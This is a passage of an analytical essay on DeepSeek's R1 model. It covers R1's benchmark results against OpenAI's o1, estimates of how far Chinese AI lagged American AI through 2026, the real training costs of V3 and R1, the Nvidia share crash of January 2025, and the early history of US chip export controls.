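The starter examples at first made the model worse at mathematics. Its AIME score was 59.0 after the first stage, well below R1-Zero's 77.9, and later stages raised it to 74.0, 78.1 and finally 79.8. The extra stages therefore added less than two points to R1-Zero's result, but the gains outside mathematics were much larger. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a rival's, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6.

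### R1's scores and o1's

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. The scores below are percentages, except for the Codeforces ratings.

| Test | What it covers | V3 | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | A broader set of mathematics problems | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
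| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and competitive programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It was somewhat behind on science and code editing, and far behind on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and R1 scored only a little higher on SimpleQA than V3 did. I take this as a sign that OpenAI was still ahead in pretraining, though other explanations are possible.

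DeepSeek tested its own two models but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's service is difficult to access from mainland China. The comparison therefore relies on each company's tests of its own models. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the 0.6-point difference between R1 and o1 is less than a fifth of one question, which is too small to show that R1 was better.

A model can also score well because the questions were in its training data. V3's training text ran to July 2024, several months after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed text that shared long runs of words with the tests, but acknowledged that this filter cannot remove paraphrased questions. But R1 scored 78.8 percent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much of its AIME result.

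Some early independent evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model when the site adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

### How far behind R1 was in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 about five weeks after OpenAI released the version of o1 in the table, and a little over four months after o1-preview, so matching o1's scores does not show that DeepSeek had kept up with OpenAI.

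The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single scale. R1 scores 139.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside o1-preview in September 2024, scores 136.6, and the December version of o1 scores 142.7. This puts R1 somewhere between one and four months behind the best American models on sale. The scores come from two editions of the index and each is uncertain by two points or more, so they don't support a more exact estimate.

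On 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, OpenAI announced a better model, o3, the successor to o1. It released o3 in April 2025. The released version scores 146.8 on the index, more than seven points above R1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven points is about six months of progress. The o3 announced in December may have differed slightly from the released version, but it was clearly well ahead of R1. Anyone who said in January 2025 that China had caught up was comparing R1 with o1, which OpenAI had already surpassed internally.

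Amodei's estimate was about V3, which he thought came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He based this on training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before. He added that Sonnet was still notably better on many tests. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls in the essay, so he had reason to play down a Chinese model, but not to dismiss it. But DeepSeek's own figures support him on real-world coding, which he had singled out as the area where Sonnet was much better. The October 2024 version of Sonnet beat V3 on fixing real software by 50.8 to 42.0, although V3 beat it on AIME by 39.2 to 16.0.

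R1 was only one to four months behind American models, while V3 was 7 to 10 months behind. Amodei's explanation was that reasoning training was so new that nobody had spent much on it yet. Spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to get huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. DeepSeek's figures fit this, since the reasoning stage used about a twentieth of the chip-hours that V3 had needed. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end soon, as companies increased their spending on the reasoning stage to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

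DeepSeek also had the advantage of going second. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, an early analysis of the two models, pointed out that imitation is easier than trailblazing. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reasoning training worked, and a company risks much less by trying a method it knows can work. This helps a follower stay close behind but doesn't help it get ahead.

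### What V3 and the preview had already shown

Most of what R1 showed about the capability gap was already public before 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests ten weeks after o1-preview came out. DeepSeek then released V3 in December. Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and thought people should have taken notice then. He found R1 much less interesting as engineering because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

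DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could run the model on whatever they liked. It had reported only scores for the preview, and a sceptic could suspect that the company had tuned that model to do well on two tests. R1 also matched the finished o1 on programming as well as mathematics, whereas the preview had matched only OpenAI's early version. The paper explained the method in enough detail for others to try it.

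Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who already knew about V3 and the preview gave R1 a probability of 0.9 if the narrow-lead claim was true, and 0.45 if China was really years behind and the preview had been a stunt. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so R1 should have doubled that person's odds in favor of the narrow-lead claim. If all the releases together justified a tenfold shift in the odds, the two models from 2024 had already justified a fivefold shift. Many people made the whole adjustment in the last week of January, because that was when they first heard of DeepSeek.

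### The gap in 2025 and 2026

If Amodei was right about the crossover point, the gap should have widened again after January 2025. It did, but not by much.

Epoch measures the gap by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and counting the time since the best American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum came in May 2024, just as a Chinese model passed GPT-4. R1 was part of a sharp narrowing that began before its release and was over by mid-2025. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, then eight months old.

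Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, edged past o3 in late January 2026 with Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 make it possible to place the later Chinese models in the same way as R1:

| Chinese model | Released | Score | An American model just below | An American model just above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | o1, December 2024 (142.7) |
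| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | Grok 4, July 2025 (147.4) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (153.5) |

By this reckoning K2.5 was about six months behind and K2.6 between five and eight, against one to four for R1.

Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. This gap is similar to the one between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the open models three months behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the average lag since January 2026 at four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

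The US government's estimates of the gap are larger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested R1, an updated R1 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 against four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost all tests. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

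In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American ones. In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI reached this figure with a statistical method from educational testing, treating AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method assumes that a model's probability of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about twelve times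 V4 Pro's.

DeepSeek's own tests had made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains most of the difference:

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 90% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, software engineering (not public) | 44% | 78% |
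| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cybersecurity | 32% | 71% |

V4 Pro did best on the kinds of mathematics and science questions that have circulated for years, and worst on puzzles and long practical tasks, including two sets that developers could not have trained on. R1 had shown the same pattern to a lesser degree.

CAISI has a stake in the results. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, and the Commerce Secretary greeted its 2025 results by declaring that "American AI dominates". This worries me less because CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the scores and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results. The best estimate of the gap with American models in spring 2026 is probably between Epoch's four or five months and CAISI's eight.

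The argument reopened when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the next big Chinese release, on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 of 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also came third, behind those two models, on an independent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found it much weaker at cybersecurity, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. It failed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, while leading American models succeeded in 20.

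Press reports in 2026 often gave the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to 6 percent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. The use of percentages is a bigger problem than China Daily's state ownership, because a small percentage can represent several months of progress. Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out within three days of each other in April 2026, and K2.6 scored 5 percent lower on Epoch's index, a difference equal to at least five months of progress. Percentage gaps also shrink automatically when an old test becomes too easy for all the models, as the mathematics scores in CAISI's evaluation show.

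In late November 2026, people were again discussing a widening gap. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. Gul (2026) emphasized instead, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, that the United States had three leading companies while China had dozens of strong ones. That counts against part of Amodei's forecast. He had expected the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models to end quickly, but nearly two years later many more companies were making them, although most were some months behind the best.

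### The verdict on the narrow-lead claim

R1 vindicated the modest version of the narrow-lead claim, that China was or soon could be close behind. Schmidt's spring 2024 estimate that America led by two or three years was far too high. R1 alone might have been a fluke, because it came at the crossover point, when catching up was unusually easy. The record since then is better evidence. Chinese developers stayed roughly four to nine months behind through 2025 and 2026, even as American companies spent far more on reasoning training, and several companies took turns as China's leading developer.

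Schmidt's later claim that the United States was falling behind has held up no better than his first. Every model that set a new high on Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and CAISI still found a clear American lead in 2026.

Aschenbrenner's forecast is harder to judge. He expected American labs to stay "well ahead" unless China stole their methods and built on an enormous scale. Most readers would not call a seven-month lead "well ahead". Unless theft or a state programme turns out to explain R1, his forecast was too confident about the American lead, though his general warning that China could become competitive looks right.

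A seven-month lead also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. Before reasoning models, scores on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year, so seven months equaled about 3.5 points. Scores now rise by 14 points a year, which makes seven months equal to about 8 points, so the gap can more than double even if Chinese developers stay the same number of months behind.

Aschenbrenner's plan, though, depends on how many months ahead the United States is. If CAISI's estimate of eight months is right, the six-month safety pause he had in mind would leave a lead of about two months.

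## What R1 cost and why Nvidia's shares fell

In late January 2025, investors worried more about R1's cost than about its test scores. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), typical of the coverage on 27 January, reported that DeepSeek had spent "only $5.6 million developing its model", which was "peanuts" beside the billions American companies had put into AI.

DeepSeek had published that figure itself, but it covered only one training run, while the billions covered American companies' spending on research, chips and data centres for all their models. People were confusing the cost of the final training run with the cost of all the research that led up to it and the value of the company's chips.

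### The cost of the final run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 H800 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the final adjustments. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, at which the total of 2,788,000 chip-hours would cost $5.576 million.

DeepSeek did not pay that amount, because it used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At about $20,000 a chip, buying the cluster would have cost around $41 million. DeepSeek also stated beside the total that it had left out earlier research and experiments, and readers could have seen this in December 2024, before the confusion in January.

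The $5.6 million does not include the reasoning stage that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek gave no cost for that stage in January 2025. It did so in September, in material published with the peer-reviewed version of its paper, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. *DeepSeek-R1* now gives these figures:

| Step | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
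| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. These figures leave out trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on its older A100s. With the V3 run included, the final runs for R1 cost about $5.9 million. People who quoted $5.6 million for R1 in January were close to that total, though their figure was for V3 alone.

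Many people suspected that DeepSeek was lying. The most detailed check is Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text. With V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

Given the reported chip-hours, this means the H800s did about 23 percent of the arithmetic they theoretically could, which is a low rate. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost, and concluded that it was if anything high for such a model.

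Moving data between chips may explain the low rate. In a mixture of experts, several blocks of the network process each token, and most of those blocks sit on different chips. Epoch AI calculated that if all this traffic had gone over the cluster's slower network, sending the tokens to the blocks would have taken 11 days of a 55-day run. The results then have to be sent back, and training repeats much of the traffic in the other direction. DeepSeek reduced the delay by doing arithmetic while the data moved and by sending tokens to blocks on nearby chips where it could.

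*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas and reached a similar estimate of about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3. Both checks assume that DeepSeek's reported figure of 14.8 trillion tokens is accurate. They show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but the company could have spent more if it trained on more text than it reported.

Epoch AI's estimate for the reasoning stage was less accurate. Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost, Epoch AI put it at about $1 million, more than three times the real figure. It had assumed, from an older DeepSeek paper, that the model wrote 65,536 answers per training step, when the number was 512. That error alone should have made the estimate far more than three times too high. Presumably each answer also took far more chip time than Epoch AI had assumed, partly because the answers were longer, and this mostly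 offset the first error.

### The cost of the research and the value of the chips

Companies usually spend much more on experiments than on the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies whose spending outsiders can estimate. Final runs took up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

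DeepSeek has not published its own share. If it was in the same range, the computing behind V3 and R1 cost between $26 million ($5.9 million ÷ 0.226) and $61 million ($5.9 million ÷ 0.096). This is a rough guess based on three other companies, and it leaves out salaries. It suggests that the full research bill was several times the famous number but far less than a billion dollars.

A company that follows others can probably skip some of their experiments. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so their data don't establish how much DeepSeek saved by following.

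DeepSeek's chips are worth even more. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates*, a 31 January report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. They thought these included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which raises a legal question about export controls. Amodei put the cost of 50,000 such chips at around $1 billion, but warned that he could not be certain the report was true.

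Patel and colleagues gave a higher total of about $1.6 billion for servers, plus $944 million to operate them. They were "confident" only that spending on hardware had passed $500 million. The company and the fund shared the machines and used them for trading, research, training and serving customers. The 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have been about 4 percent of the reported stock.

| Quantity | Amount | Basis |
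| --- | --- | --- |
| Final run of V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's chip-hours at an assumed rent |
| Reasoning stage of R1 | $0.3 million | The same, disclosed in September 2025 |
| Computing for the research behind both | Perhaps $26 million to $61 million | Extrapolation from three other companies |
| 50,000 Hopper chips | About $1 billion | Amodei's estimate from a reported count |
| All servers | About $1.6 billion | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |

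Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure "wrong" and compared it to quoting one part from a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole. This doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's finding that the number was plausible, because Epoch AI was checking the cost of the training run, while Patel and colleagues were estimating what a company has to spend to be able to do such a run.

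They did disagree about the reasoning stage. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had deliberately left the cost of this stage out of the January paper, because the amount of computing would have shown that the company had more chips than it had suggested. If the later disclosure of 512 chips is true, DeepSeek had little to hide, since that is a small cluster.

DeepSeek charged users $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin rather than to DeepSeek's efficiency, since DeepSeek was selling at close to what the computing cost it. Patel and colleagues also thought DeepSeek was making no money on R1. They pointed out that Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model a month earlier, and hardly anyone had noticed.

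### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

The fair comparison for the cost of V3's training run is the cost of another model's training run. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model closest to V3, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's run cost about a ninth to a quarter as much.

Amodei argued that a saving of this size was normal. His reasoning has three steps:

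1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year.
2. V3 was weaker than the best American models, by about a factor of two. He means that an American company could have matched V3 with half the computing it had spent on its own model.
3. So a model like V3, built a year after the American ones, should cost about 4 × 2 = 8 times less.

Written as a formula:

expected cost = cost of the American model ÷ (yearly fall^years × weakness factor)

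By this estimate, if Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost $3.75 million. DeepSeek spent $5.6 million. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Two of his inputs are guesses. He introduced the fourfold rate with "I'd guess", and his team's published 2020 estimate was 1.68-fold a year. That estimate covered better algorithms but not cheaper hardware, and he thought progress had since sped up. He introduced the factor of two with "let's say" and called it generous to DeepSeek. He also declined to give the exact cost of Sonnet, which only Anthropic knows.

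Amodei also allowed a full year of progress, but by his own account Anthropic trained Sonnet only 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3. The table shows the formula's results for a $30 million Sonnet and a weakness factor of two, using his rates and Epoch AI's estimate, which RAND also used, that the computing needed halves every eight months.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected cost after 12 months | Expected cost after 8 months |
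| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | $3.8 million | $6.0 million |
| 2.8-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | $5.3 million | $7.5 million |
| 1.7-fold (the 2020 estimate) | $8.9 million | $10.6 million |

V3's $5.6 million is within a factor of two of every figure in the table. This supports Amodei's main point that V3 cost roughly what the trend would have predicted and was nowhere near a hundred times cheaper. His "probably not even that" is weaker, because with eight months of progress V3 comes out slightly cheaper than the trend even at his own fourfold rate. V3 is also cheaper than the trend if it was as good as Sonnet, as DeepSeek more or less claimed in its report.

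V3 looks far more impressive next to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American model with published training hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.79 million H800-hours with Llama's 30.84 million hours on better chips, and rates V3 as good or better. Meta had released Llama in July 2024, and five months of progress at Amodei's rate would explain a 1.8-fold reduction in training hours, but the actual reduction was about 11-fold. Much of the rest probably comes from the design, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3.

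Published dollar figures exaggerated the difference further. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) quotes a Stanford AI Index estimate of about $170 million for the Llama run, 30 times the figure for V3. At the rent DeepSeek assumed, $2 an hour, Llama's chip-hours would cost about $62 million, so nearly two thirds of the apparent dollar gap comes from different accounting.

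Outsiders could see Meta's training hours but not Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which may be why V3 seemed to break the trend. V3 beat the best American open model by a wide margin, but the closed American models were probably also much cheaper to train than Llama. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency.

### What happened on 27 January 2025

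Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that Monday. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* put the loss in market value at $589 billion, more than twice the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. Reuters put the loss at $593 billion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell nearly 3 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent.

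Shares in other companies that supply the AI industry fell with Nvidia's. The chip designers Broadcom and Marvell lost 17.4 and 19.1 percent, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. The power companies Vistra and Constellation Energy fell further, by more than 28 percent and by 20.8 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout*. Investors had bought these power shares because data centres use so much electricity. Chip, power and infrastructure companies tied to AI together lost more than $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025).

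Shares in the big buyers of chips fell only modestly or rose. Taboga's figures show Microsoft down 2.1 percent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, down 4.2 percent, with Amazon up 0.2 percent and Meta up 1.9 percent. Investors seem to have been betting that AI would need less hardware. If they had concluded that Chinese companies were about to defeat American ones, they would hardly have bid up Meta, which had a competing open model.

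Event studies support this reading. An event study estimates how a share would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and attributes any difference from its actual movement, called the abnormal return, to the news. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) applied this method to 21–28 January. American companies that had talked a lot about generative AI in their earnings calls gained 1.2 percent relative to those that had not. Zhao valued the gain to the 733 likely users of AI at about $200 billion. AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6 percent.

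The study is preliminary, and other news was also moving prices. On the Sunday, Donald Trump had threatened Colombia with tariffs, and companies were reporting earnings. Zhao sorted companies by how often they mentioned tariffs and found no similar effect. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a second event study, also found a significant loss for American chip companies. Investors apparently expected cheap AI to help companies that use it and hurt those that supply it.

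### Why the fall came a week after R1

Taboga finds that prices moved mainly between Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January. By that Monday, R1 had been out for a week and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure had been public since December. If investors had understood both immediately, Nvidia's shares should have fallen in December or on 21 January, the first day of trading after R1's release.

More people heard about R1 that weekend, but no new technical facts about it came out. In Zhao's data, American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the release date, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) likewise describes immediate interest among machine-learning specialists and a public reaction that peaked a week later.

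The app's success was a strange reason to sell Nvidia shares, because chatbots use computing power for every answer, so a popular app increases demand for chips. It was a better reason to worry about OpenAI, which sells chatbot subscriptions.

That week Trump had also announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to build data centres. On Friday Meta said it would spend up to $65 billion in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024, and its shares reached a record high. Investors who had just heard these figures found the story of a $6 million model much more alarming, even though they were comparing the cost of a single training run with a whole company's budget.

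The most likely explanation is that the news spread slowly at first and then very quickly. Specialists had known about V3 for a month, and most of them did not think it was bad for Nvidia. By the time ordinary investors heard about it, the story no longer mentioned that the cost figure excluded research. On 28 January Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for leaving those costs out, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

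### The reasoning behind the sale

Before R1, as a Morningstar analyst put it in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*, the case for investing in AI suppliers was that "more spending led to better outcomes for AI models". The case for selling Nvidia went roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek matched the best American models with far fewer chips, so AI of a given quality now needs fewer chips.
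2. The world wants a fixed amount of AI at a fixed quality.
3. Therefore companies will buy fewer chips.

The first premise was true but exaggerated. Costs had been falling quickly for years, and V3's cost was roughly in line with that trend, so investors who already expected the trend had little reason to revise their forecasts.

The second premise was false. When training becomes cheaper, AI companies can make the same model for less or a better model for the same money. Two days after the crash, Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and wrote that companies nearly always choose the better model because it is worth so much more. He predicted that they would apply DeepSeek's savings to multibillion-dollar training runs and keep increasing their budgets.

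The same applies to use. Suppose that the chips needed for each unit of AI work fall by a factor of k, and that the amount of work people want rises by k^e, where e measures how strongly demand responds to cost. Then:

chips needed after ÷ chips needed before = k^(e − 1)

With an eightfold saving and no response in demand (e = 0), the world needs one eighth as many chips. With e = 1 it needs as many as before, and with e = 1.5, 2.8 times as many. Economists call this last outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The bet against Nvidia made sense only if e was well below 1.

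Nobody knew e, the elasticity of demand, in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought people were overusing the Jevons paradox, but that it was closer to the truth than predictions of a glut. They reported that DeepSeek's models were already raising H100 prices. On the day of the crash, Nvidia replied that running models takes large numbers of its chips. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but R1's long chains of thought were a reason to expect more computing per question.

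### AI spending and Nvidia's sales since

Use of AI has grown much faster than costs have fallen. Taboga tracks OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026, about 110 times as much. At Amodei's rate, costs would have fallen eightfold over those eighteen months. OpenRouter is a small and fast-growing part of the market, so its growth overstates the growth in total use, but demand for chips would have fallen only if total use had grown less than eightfold.

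The third step of the argument, that companies would buy fewer chips, was wrong by a wide margin. Taboga finds no decline in demand for AI chips after R1's release, and reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

American AI companies did not cut their budgets in response to DeepSeek's low spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

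These results don't prove that everyone who sold in January 2025 was foolish. A 17 percent fall would fit investors suddenly seeing a one-in-three chance that Nvidia would turn out to be worth half as much, and that risk could have been real even though it never materialized. But the main basis available for such an estimate was the comparison between $5.6 million and "billions", which was already mistaken at the time.

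Some sellers worried instead that American companies were spending more on AI than they would ever earn from it. Nvidia's revenue doesn't show whether they were right, because it measures what those companies spend. Investors also had more reason to worry about American AI developers than about Nvidia. The share of OpenRouter traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, although traffic to those models grew almost fortyfold.

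### What Nvidia's share price can show about China

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so the fall on 27 January shows that they had lowered their expectations for Nvidia since the Friday before. DeepSeek's nationality had little to do with the argument for selling, although politicians cited the fall as a measure of the Chinese threat. The argument would have been no stronger or weaker if a French company had published the same weights and the same $5.6 million figure.

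The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a useful comparison, because K3 was also a Chinese model near the frontier but was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, about half of OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga compared how prices moved:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
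| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

K3's Chinese competitors had the largest losses in July. Taboga warns that neither column isolates the effect of a model. In July, chip shares were already falling and the conflict between the United States and Iran was flaring up again. Still, if Nvidia's share price measured how close China was to the United States, K3 should have lowered it about as much as R1 did. Taboga's explanation is that investors took R1 as news about how many chips AI needs, and K3 as news that another company could sell a model of that quality.

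The crash adds almost no evidence about the 2024 warnings beyond what R1's scores had already shown, because investors had no private information about Chinese laboratories. The size of the fall does show that a cheap, strong model from China surprised them, and that they had not read the V3 report very carefully. Their surprise fits the evidence that most Americans in 2024 thought China was well behind.

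Nvidia's shares could even fall on news that was bad for Chinese AI. A complete ban on selling chips to China would reduce both Nvidia's sales and DeepSeek's access to computing power. Lifting the controls would increase both, and investors would probably welcome it.

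## Whether R1 undermined the case for denying China chips

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, two commentaries reached opposite conclusions about what DeepSeek meant for American chip controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese AI. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's models made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

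They disagreed partly because people expect different things from the controls. The strong version of the chip-denial claim is that China stays years behind the frontier, and the weak version is that China only reaches it later. A third version, about deployment, is that China can build a good model but can't run it for as many users, companies and soldiers as it would like.

### What officials said the controls were for

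Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the first rule three weeks before it was issued. He said the United States had used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Kevin Wolf, an export controls specialist, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

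Sullivan wanted a lead in chips and set no target for AI models. His example of successful controls was the restrictions on Russia, which he said had imposed "tremendous costs" and could weaken an adversary's forces over time. His argument is closer to the weak version than to the strong one.

The October 2022 rule was mostly about weapons. Its stated aim, as quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), was to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". ChatGPT was released almost two months later, and few people in government were thinking about chatbots when the rule was issued.

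By October 2023 the emphasis had moved to AI models. The preamble to the new rule, published on govinfo (2023), states that China wanted advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models that would help it surpass the American military. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the rule in its *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* as restricting access to the chips "needed to train frontier AI models". The law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023) likewise says the rules were targeted "in large part, at inhibiting the development of 'frontier' AI models" in China.

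"Inhibiting" could mean preventing or slowing. But officials who restrict the chips needed to train frontier models presumably hope Chinese companies won't train any, so the 2023 rules come closest to the strong version. The preamble also uses the word "deployment", which shows that officials had the deployment version in mind by then.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limits and China could use it for AI, she would restrict it the next day. But a year later, a month before R1, she told the *Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was a fool's errand and that investment at home mattered more. Sullivan was more confident in October 2024, when he told the National Defense University that advanced AI "requires large volumes of advanced chips", according to Boston Global Forum's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan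 on AI and National Security* (2024).

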